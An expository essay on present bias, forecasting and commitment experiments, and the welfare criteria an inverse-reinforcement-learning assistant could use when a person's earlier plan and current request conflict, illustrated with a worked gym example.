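In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) asked 100 participants over seven weeks to choose how many transcription tasks to do at various wages, either immediately or on later dates. Participants also predicted what they would choose when the work was due. They chose 10 to 12 percent fewer tasks when the work was immediate than when it was on any future date, which implied a β of 0.83.

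Augenblick and Rabin use the predictions to estimate that participants understood only 9 to 18 percent of their present bias. With a β of 0.83, that corresponds to a β̂ of about 0.97 to 0.98, so on average participants were close to fully naive.

Cerrone and colleagues reached a different conclusion in a three-day online experiment. On each day, participants chose how many jobs to do that day and on the remaining days, at wages from 1p to 9p per job. Each additional job required more transcription than the one before, so three jobs took 6 tasks and thirteen took 91. Participants also predicted their own later choices. All payments arrived on the third day. The researchers could therefore compare immediate work with later work, and delayed pay with same-day pay, without assuming that people discount work and money in the same way.

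On average, participants chose 4.2 fewer tasks, or 14 percent, when the work was due that day. Their predictions implied a difference of 3.1 tasks. Depending on the model's details, the estimated β for effort was 0.70 to 0.79 and β̂ was 0.80 to 0.88. For money, the estimated β was 0.95 to 1.09, not significantly different from 1. About three quarters of participants correctly predicted the direction of their own bias.

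The two experiments therefore agree about present bias but disagree about how well people foresee it. The assumption that work and money can be treated alike probably does not explain the disagreement, because participants looked more sophisticated when Cerrone and colleagues imposed it on their own data. Augenblick and Rabin also reminded participants of their predictions before the final choice, but that should have brought choices closer to predictions and so made people look more sophisticated too. A more plausible explanation is that people find it easier to predict their behaviour one or two days ahead than several weeks ahead.

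The newer estimates are also open to doubt. Of 101 participants with usable data, Cerrone and colleagues dropped the 21 who most often broke rules that the researchers expected any rational person to follow. One rule was to accept at least as much work on a later date as on an earlier one. But some people want to get unpleasant work over with, so excluding those who often chose less work for later dates could make the rest look more present-biased.

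The incentive to forecast accurately was also weak. Participants could earn 20p if one randomly chosen prediction was within two jobs of what they later chose, and 87 percent of predictions were. But present bias changed choices by only about half a job on average, so a person could ignore it and usually still earn the bonus. Cerrone and colleagues kept the reward small because, if accurate forecasts paid well, a sophisticated person could predict a lot of work to give their later self a reason to do it. The forecast would then serve as a commitment, and the observer could no longer use it to measure what the person expected.

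### Offers of commitment

Abbring and colleagues proposed using demand for commitment to identify present bias, but in experiments people rarely pay much for it.

In week 4 of their experiment, Augenblick and colleagues let participants largely commit to a plan for dividing their work. Participants would divide the work once in advance and again later, and only one division would count. Normally the advance division had a 10 percent chance of counting and the later one 90 percent, but participants could choose to reverse these probabilities. When reversing them was free, 47 of the 80 participants did so. When it cost 25 cents, 91 percent refused. When they were paid 25 cents to accept, 90 percent did.

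When the commitment was free, 47 of the 80 participants accepted it. If they had all decided by tossing a coin, 47 or more would have accepted about 7 percent of the time, so the total alone is weak evidence that anyone wanted the commitment. Those who accepted had earlier cut their immediate work by an average of 3.6 tasks when given the chance to revise their plans, compared with 0.9 tasks for those who refused. This difference is more informative, because we would expect it if some people knew that they were present-biased.

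New information could still affect whether people commit. The consistent person who signs up for exercise but usually skips it would refuse a strict commitment, because choosing on the day is worth 1.2 on average and being forced to exercise is worth only 0.32. A consistent person who expected to learn nothing new would be indifferent, and might accept a commitment that cost nothing. Strack and Taubinsky conclude that adding data on commitment does not solve the problem of identifying time inconsistency from revised plans. They also find that Augenblick and colleagues' commitment data do not greatly narrow the range of time preferences that fit.

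Outside the laboratory, researchers have offered people commitments with larger, lasting consequences. Halevy reports that in a study by Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), 28 percent of people showed present bias in hypothetical choices about money, and that these people were more likely to open a savings account that restricted withdrawals. Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan found that, 35 percent of the time, workers chose pay schemes designed to commit them to effort. In a study by Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 11 percent of smokers accepted the offer of a commitment account to help them quit. These take-up rates do not measure how many people are present-biased, because naive people refuse commitments they see no need for, and sophisticated people may refuse in case they need the money.

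Carrera et al. (2022) raised the concern that people may also accept a commitment to exercise more because they are confused or feel social pressure. An observer can check for this by also offering a commitment to exercise *less*. A person who wants to exercise more should refuse it, so someone who accepts both offers is probably not revealing a conflict between present and future wishes.

Cerrone and colleagues report that Carrera and co-authors also found that making people more sophisticated can reduce their demand for commitment. This can happen when a commitment is too weak to change what people do. Suppose the person in the exercise example, with β = 0.6 and δ = 1, can agree today to pay a penalty of 1 tomorrow if they don't exercise.

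| Expected present bias | Expected value of exercising tomorrow | Expected effect of the penalty | Accepts today |
|---|---|---|---|
| β̂ = 1 (naive) | 2 | None, since they expect to exercise anyway | No reason to |
| β̂ = 0.75 (partly naive) | −0.5 | They would exercise to avoid losing 1 | Yes |
| β̂ = 0.6 (sophisticated) | −2 | They would skip it and pay 1 | No |

Only the partly naive person wants this contract, and they wrongly expect it to make them exercise. Tomorrow, exercising will be worth −2 to them, so they will skip it and pay the penalty. An observer who used the contract as a test of sophistication would misclassify both the partly naive person and the sophisticated one.

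Accepting a commitment also doesn't establish that it will help. Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002) reported that evenly spaced deadlines imposed by the experimenter reduced procrastination. *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance”* (2024) repeated the experiment and found that changing the deadlines had a negligible effect on all three measures of performance. Participants may still want deadlines, since the repeated part of the original work tested whether deadlines improve performance, not whether people ask for them.

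### What an IRL system would have to collect

An ordinary IRL data set records the situation a person was in and the action they took. To use the evidence from these experiments, a system would also need to record when the person made each choice and when the choice took effect. A person choosing n steps ahead weights the resulting rewards by d(n), d(n+1) and so on, while a person choosing on the day weights them by d(0), d(1) and so on. A model that includes both dates can fit a single set of rewards to both choices. Without the dates, the system would treat a person who signed up for the gym and then stayed at home as someone with noisy preferences.

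The system would need four kinds of observation:

- **Dated plans.** The person chooses in advance, and the choice has a known and preferably high chance of taking effect. Calendar entries are a poor substitute because they mix wishes with forecasts.
- **Repeated choices over the same options.** The system asks again when the date arrives, in the same setting and on enough occasions to average over good and bad days. It varies the stakes to learn how costly the action is, and expresses them in something whose value stays stable, such as a payment months away.
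- **Forecasts.** The person predicts what they will do when they are free to choose, and the system compares the prediction with what they do. Any reward for accuracy has to be too small to change their behaviour, but the scoring must be precise enough to detect the bias.
- **Offers of commitment.** The system offers them at several prices and strengths, including commitments to do the opposite. It records refusals as well as acceptances.

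Collecting these data for every decision would be intrusive, so a system might have to focus on the few decisions where a mistake would do serious harm. Present bias about money seems to predict present bias about work only weakly, so the system could not safely apply answers about one kind of decision to another.

The experiments also averaged over 80 to 100 people, whereas a system acting for one person needs that person's own preferences. Augenblick and colleagues found that individual estimates were imprecise and sometimes unstable. They got usable values of β only by assuming that everyone's dislike of the tasks grew at the same rate, which rules out one of the differences in taste that IRL is supposed to infer.

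Strack and Taubinsky report that stable differences between people explain only a small part of the variation in how participants revise their plans. Someone who postpones an unusual amount of work this week may be having a bad week. A system would therefore need to observe the same person's plans, forecasts and choices over many weeks before it could treat postponement as a lasting trait.

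## Which of a person's conflicting preferences should count

Suppose an observer has overcome all these difficulties and knows a person's rewards, β, δ and planning method exactly. The person has bought a gym membership and asked an automated assistant to make sure they exercise. At the gym door, they ask the assistant to order a taxi home. With the rewards from the gym example, β = 0.5 and δ = 1, the three possible outcomes have these values:

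| Point of view | Buy, exercise, enjoy | Go home at once | Buy, then go home |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6 | 0 | −1 |
| At the gym door | −1 | no longer possible | 0 |
| At the start, with β set to 1 | 13 | 0 | −1 |

Each request reflects what the person wanted at the time, so more data would only confirm the conflict. The assistant needs a *welfare criterion*, a rule for deciding which outcomes are better for the person.

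### Removing the present bias

Economists who use the quasi-hyperbolic model often apply the *long-run criterion*, associated with Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin, which sets β to 1 and keeps δ. Under this criterion, exercising is worth −16 + 30 = 14 at the door, so the assistant should discourage the person from leaving.

The best argument for the long-run criterion is that β affects a trade-off only when part of it is immediate. On every day before the planned exercise, the person weighs the effort against the benefits using δ alone, and wants to exercise. They change their mind only on the day itself, so the criterion follows the view they hold nearly all the time.

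Bernheim and Rangel (2008) question this argument in *Beyond Revealed Preference*. Counting dates favours the long-run view, but counting the occasions on which people usually make such decisions might favour the short-run view. A rare point of view may also be the best informed. For example, someone might fully appreciate how tired they are only when about to exercise.

The long-run criterion can also override the plan made at the start. Suppose the membership costs 10 instead of 1. At the start, the full plan is worth −10 + 0.5 × 14 = −3, so the person does not want to join. With β set to 1, it is worth 4, so under this criterion the assistant should sign them up. The person would have approved of the purchase only at some earlier date, since they don't want the membership now and won't want to use it at the door.

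Setting β to 1 also assumes that the person's underlying preferences are patient and that present bias distorts them. *Escaping Paternalism Book Club*, a blog series on a book by Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman, reports their argument that the preferences paternalists call "true" are often just as questionable. They argue, for example, that hyperbolic discounting could come from how people perceive time.

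For example, suppose a delay of t steps feels like ln(1+t) steps, and the person discounts exponentially in felt time. The weight on a reward is then e^(−ln(1+t)) = 1/(1+t), which is hyperbolic discounting with k = 1. Correcting this person's sense of time alone would change the weights to e^(−t), or 1, 0.37 and 0.14 for the first three steps. The original gym plan would then be worth −1 − 5.9 + 4.1 = −2.8, so the person would no longer want to join. The correction would make this person less patient, contrary to the long-run criterion's assumption that correcting errors makes people more patient.

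### Respecting the person who is choosing now

The assistant could instead order the taxi. Bernheim and Rangel describe the view that people properly appreciate a reward only in the moment and overintellectualise it from a distance. The person was imagining the effort of exercising when they made the plan, but they can feel it at the door. Obeying the current request also leaves them in control.

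However, the person was also making a choice when they asked for help. If the assistant always obeys the latest request, it can never offer a commitment. At the start, this person would pay up to 6 for a guarantee that they will exercise, but the guarantee would be worthless if they could cancel it at the door.

There may also be specific reasons to distrust a choice made in the moment. In earlier work on addiction, Bernheim and Rangel cited evidence that repeated drug use disrupts the brain's system for forecasting rewards when the user encounters cues associated with the drug. They concluded that welfare judgements should rely on choices made under other conditions, such as advance commitments. This could justify giving less weight to a smoker's choice beside an open packet of cigarettes, but ignoring a tired gym-goer's choice would require similar evidence about tiredness.

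### Requiring the successive selves to agree

Another approach treats the person at each date as a separate self. Under the *multi-self Pareto criterion*, one outcome is better than another if at least one self prefers it and no self prefers the other.

This criterion rules out buying a membership and then going home. The self at the start prefers going home at once, and the later selves don't mind either way if they ignore past costs. But the criterion can't rank exercising against going home, because the self at the start wants to exercise and the self at the door doesn't. By the time the person asks for a taxi, they have already paid for the membership, so the criterion doesn't help the assistant.

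Bernheim and Rangel criticise the usual assumption that each self cares only about the present and future. Nobody can choose their past, so no choice could test this assumption, and it has odd consequences. Suppose a time-consistent person has $300 to spend over three days. Saving all of it for the last day counts as optimal, even if the person has never wanted to spend it that way, because the self on that day would object to any other division.

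Their alternative is to accept a plan only if it remains optimal whatever the later selves feel about the past. For ordinary decisions about spending over time, they prove that only the first self's favourite plan passes this test. It passes because the first self has no past to consider and would veto any change to it. Every other plan fails because, under some possible attitude to the past, all the later selves would join the first in preferring a different plan.

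Bernheim and Rangel point out that this supports the judgements behind the long-run criterion if the first period is short. But the support weakens once the plan is under way. At the gym door, the person has already bought the membership, so their feelings about the purchase are no reason to prefer either exercising or going home. Both options then pass the test.

### Relying on choices that never conflict

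Bernheim and Rangel's main proposal compares options using the person's choices, without dividing the person into selves or trying to determine what they really want. Option x is *unambiguously chosen* over option y if the person never chooses y when x is available, in any situation that the analyst considers relevant to welfare, including decisions made at different times. If the person chooses x in advance and y on the day, neither option is unambiguously chosen over the other.

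They prove that these rankings never form a cycle, such as x over y, y over z and z over x. They also prove that the rule ranks as many options as possible without overruling any of the person's relevant choices.

The rule can still leave much undecided. Suppose a sophisticated person has β = 0.6 and a δ just below 1. They can take only one of 10 now, 16 after one step, 25 after two steps or 40 after three.

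- After two steps, waiting for the 40 is worth 24, so they would take the 25.
- After one step, they foresee this. Waiting is worth only 0.6 × 25 = 15, so they would take the 16.
- At the start, waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 16 = 9.6, so they take the 10.

Yet if they had to commit at the start to either the 10 or the 40, they would value the 40 at 24 and choose it. They choose the 10 in one situation and the 40 in another, so neither is unambiguously chosen over the other.

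Under Bernheim and Rangel's theorem for quasi-hyperbolic discounters, a later payoff is unambiguously chosen over an immediate one only if it is still larger after being multiplied by βδ once for each step of delay. A payoff three steps away therefore has to exceed about 46 to beat 10 now. In a binding choice at the start, the person would wait for anything above about 17, and by the long-run criterion, waiting would be better for anything much above 10.

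If the steps are days, even a mild present bias of β = 0.95 cuts the weight on a payoff a month away to about a fifth. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that in such cases their rule may be useful for short-term procrastination but not for retirement saving.

Bernheim and Rangel suggest settling more comparisons by excluding choices in which people misunderstood their options. A naive gym-goer buys a membership in the false belief that they will use it, so the assistant could treat the purchase as a mistake. But at the gym door, the person knows exactly what exercising would involve and still wants to go home. Excluding mistakes does not resolve the conflict between this preference and the earlier plan to exercise, and Bernheim and Rangel say that choice patterns alone can't resolve it.

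Later work draws on more kinds of evidence. *Behavioral Public Economics*, a 2018 survey by Bernheim and Taubinsky, covers self-reported well-being as well as choice-based methods, and emphasises policy recommendations that hold under a range of assumptions about behaviour.

### Doubting that there is a consistent inner agent

The economist Robert Sugden objects to the idea that each person has a consistent agent inside them, which psychological biases merely prevent from acting on its preferences. Nothing in the gym-goer's behaviour shows that they have an inner self with β = 1. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument raises a similar problem, because the discounting of later benefits in a program that describes a person's behaviour can be interpreted as either a bias or a preference.

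Sugden proposes an *opportunity criterion*, which values people's freedom to get whatever they turn out to want, even if their preferences are inconsistent. An assistant that followed it would keep both the gym and the taxi available. The criterion avoids deciding which preferences are genuine, but it gives the assistant little guidance when it must choose a default. It also counts against commitments the person has asked for, since commitments are meant to remove options.

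The criteria require different information:

| Criterion | What the assistant would need to know |
|---|---|
| Long-run | The rewards and δ, and some reason to treat β as a bias |
| The person choosing now | The current request, and whether the situation is distorting their judgement |
| Agreement among selves | The rewards, β and δ, and feelings about the past that no choice can reveal |
| Unambiguous choice | Choices between the same options at different times, with and without commitment, and evidence of any misunderstandings |
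| Opportunity | Which options each action leaves open |

Only the long-run criterion and agreement among selves require the assistant to infer rewards. The unambiguous-choice criterion uses only choices, although predicting unobserved choices may still require a model of the person's rewards. An assistant that obeyed requests would also need to judge what the person wanted when they hadn't said.

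### Choosing from very far away

Another possibility is to ignore delay altogether and rank outcomes by their undiscounted totals. A theorem in Skalse and Abate's appendix makes this tempting. Seen from n steps before an episode begins, a hyperbolic discounter's weight on a reward t steps into the episode, relative to the weight on its first reward, is

(1 + kn)/(1 + k(n + t)).

This ratio approaches 1 as n grows, because a few extra steps hardly matter when everything is far away. With k = 1, the full gym plan has these values relative to its first reward:

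| Steps before the start | Relative weights | Value of the full plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0.50, 0.33 | 1 |
| 10 | 1, 0.92, 0.85 | 9.7 |
| 100 | 1, 0.99, 0.98 | 12.6 |
| Limit | 1, 1, 1 | 13 |

An exponential discounter's relative weights are γ^t however distant the rewards are, so they approach 1 only if γ does. The theorem holds because both kinds of discounter prefer the policy with the higher undiscounted total once the weights are close enough to 1. The proof requires only that the episode is certain to end eventually, which makes very late rewards too unlikely to affect the limit.

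This seems to offer a standard based on the person's own preferences. The limiting ranking is the same for every k, so the observer would not need to estimate how impatient the person is.

But a person who discounts hyperbolically never holds the whole undiscounted ranking. With k = 1, someone choosing between a payoff of 10 at one date and a payoff of 11 fifty steps later prefers the 11 only if the earlier date is at least 500 steps away, which is more than sixteen months if the steps are days. However far away the earlier date is, there are other pairs of payoffs for which the person still prefers the smaller, earlier one.

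The result also depends on the exact form of discounting. A quasi-hyperbolic discounter compares future rewards using δ^t, however far away they are. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 24 that comes three steps after a payoff of 20 is worth 17.5 by comparison, so this person always prefers the 20 in advance. A hyperbolic discounter prefers the 24 when both payoffs are far enough away. The observer would therefore have to know which model was correct before using preferences about distant rewards as a standard.

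The exponential half of the theorem shows only that a sufficiently patient person ranks the two policies by their totals. Someone with γ = 0.5 might rank them the other way from any distance, and the theorem gives no reason to overrule that person. It also doesn't explain why preferences held long in advance should have more authority than preferences held on the day, which is what the person at the start and the person at the door disagree about. Skalse and Abate prove the limit but don't claim that people ought to follow it.

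### Carrying out the first plan

If the assistant follows the preferences the person had at the start of a plan, it has to keep track of how long ago the plan began. Skalse and Abate give an example in which a person with k = 1 can take 2 immediately or get 3 one step later. If this choice comes at the start, the options are worth 2 and 1.5, so the plan is to take the 2. If it comes two steps into the plan, the discount weights are 1/3 and 1/4, which makes the options worth 0.67 and 0.75, so the plan is to wait. A policy based only on the person's current situation can't do both.

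*Decoupling Time and Risk* gives a method for finding the right action at each time. It uses values that depend on t:

Q_t(s,a) = R(s,a) + [d(t+1)/d(t)] × max Q_{t+1}(s',a').

The maximum is over the next action a'. With k = 1, the factor d(t+1)/d(t) rises from 1/2 at the start to 10/11 at t = 9, so the agent becomes more patient as the plan proceeds. At the gym door, t is 1 and the factor is 2/3, so exercising is worth −16 + 20 = 4 and the agent goes in. If the assistant reset t to 0 at the door, the factor would be 1/2 again, exercising would be worth −16 + 15 = −1, and the assistant would order the taxi.

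For larger problems, the paper approximates hyperbolic discounting as a mixture of exponential discount functions. With k = 1, the hyperbolic weight 1/(1+t) is exactly the average of γ^t over all values of γ between 0 and 1. The algorithm learns values for a few discount factors and combines them with weights that change over time. If it used only γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, with equal weights at the start, γ = 0.9, which discounts the future less, would have 95 percent of the weight after five steps.

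*Decoupling Time and Risk* presents the person's first plan as optimal under the assumption of pre-commitment. The assistant therefore needs some other reason to hold the person to that plan, and a way to determine when it began. Someone who resolves to exercise every Monday and revises the plan every Wednesday has several possible starting points. If the assistant treats each revision as a new start, it behaves like a naive agent.

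An assistant can follow the first plan and still respond to later events, because a policy can specify what to do if the person sprains an ankle, as long as the model includes that possibility. If the person refuses to exercise for a reason that the model omits, the assistant can't tell from the plan whether the person is giving in to temptation or has learned something important.

### Asking the person

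The assistant could also ask which preference the person stands by after thinking it over. This *reflective endorsement* can add information that choices lack. Two people may smoke equally often, but one wishes to be free of the craving while the other enjoys smoking and accepts the risk. Someone at the gym door might say, "I want to go home, but I'd like you to make me stay."

Reflection can also reveal mistakes. If the gym-goer remembers that the effort always feels easier after ten minutes, they may have been reluctant because they expected the workout to feel harder than it would. The assistant could remind them that it gets easier and ask again, without having to decide whether to give more weight to the present or the future.

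However, the answer may depend on when the assistant asks. Bernheim and Rangel consider letting people choose which of their own choices should count. They point out that people have to decide this before the moment of temptation, and so from a distance, just as they made the original plan. Their decision therefore isn't an objective test of whether the view from a distance is better than the view in the moment. Asking them which of their answers should count raises the same question again, and the answers at different levels may conflict.

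Asking people afterwards is also biased. Someone enjoying the benefits of exercise has already made the effort. If they gave no weight to past effort, they would be glad they had exercised even if the effort outweighed the benefit by 40 to 30. Likewise, a person who regrets going home may be thinking only of the benefits they are missing.

Measuring how people feel, instead of asking what they endorse, would not avoid the problem. Bernheim argues that measuring well-being directly raises serious conceptual difficulties, as does inferring it from choices. In the gym example, the assistant might learn exactly how unpleasant the exercise was and how good the person felt later, but it would still have to decide how much weight to give each moment.

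Asking a person on several dates is more useful than asking once. If they endorse the plan to exercise a week ahead, at the door and the next day, the assistant has good evidence that they want help resisting the urge to leave. If they reject the plan at the door after careful thought, their preferences still conflict.

The person could also say in advance how strongly the assistant should resist. In this example, any inconvenience that made going home worse by more than 1 would make them exercise. They might agree at the start that the assistant should wait ten minutes before ordering a taxi. But if they withdrew that permission at the door, the assistant would again have to decide which request to follow.
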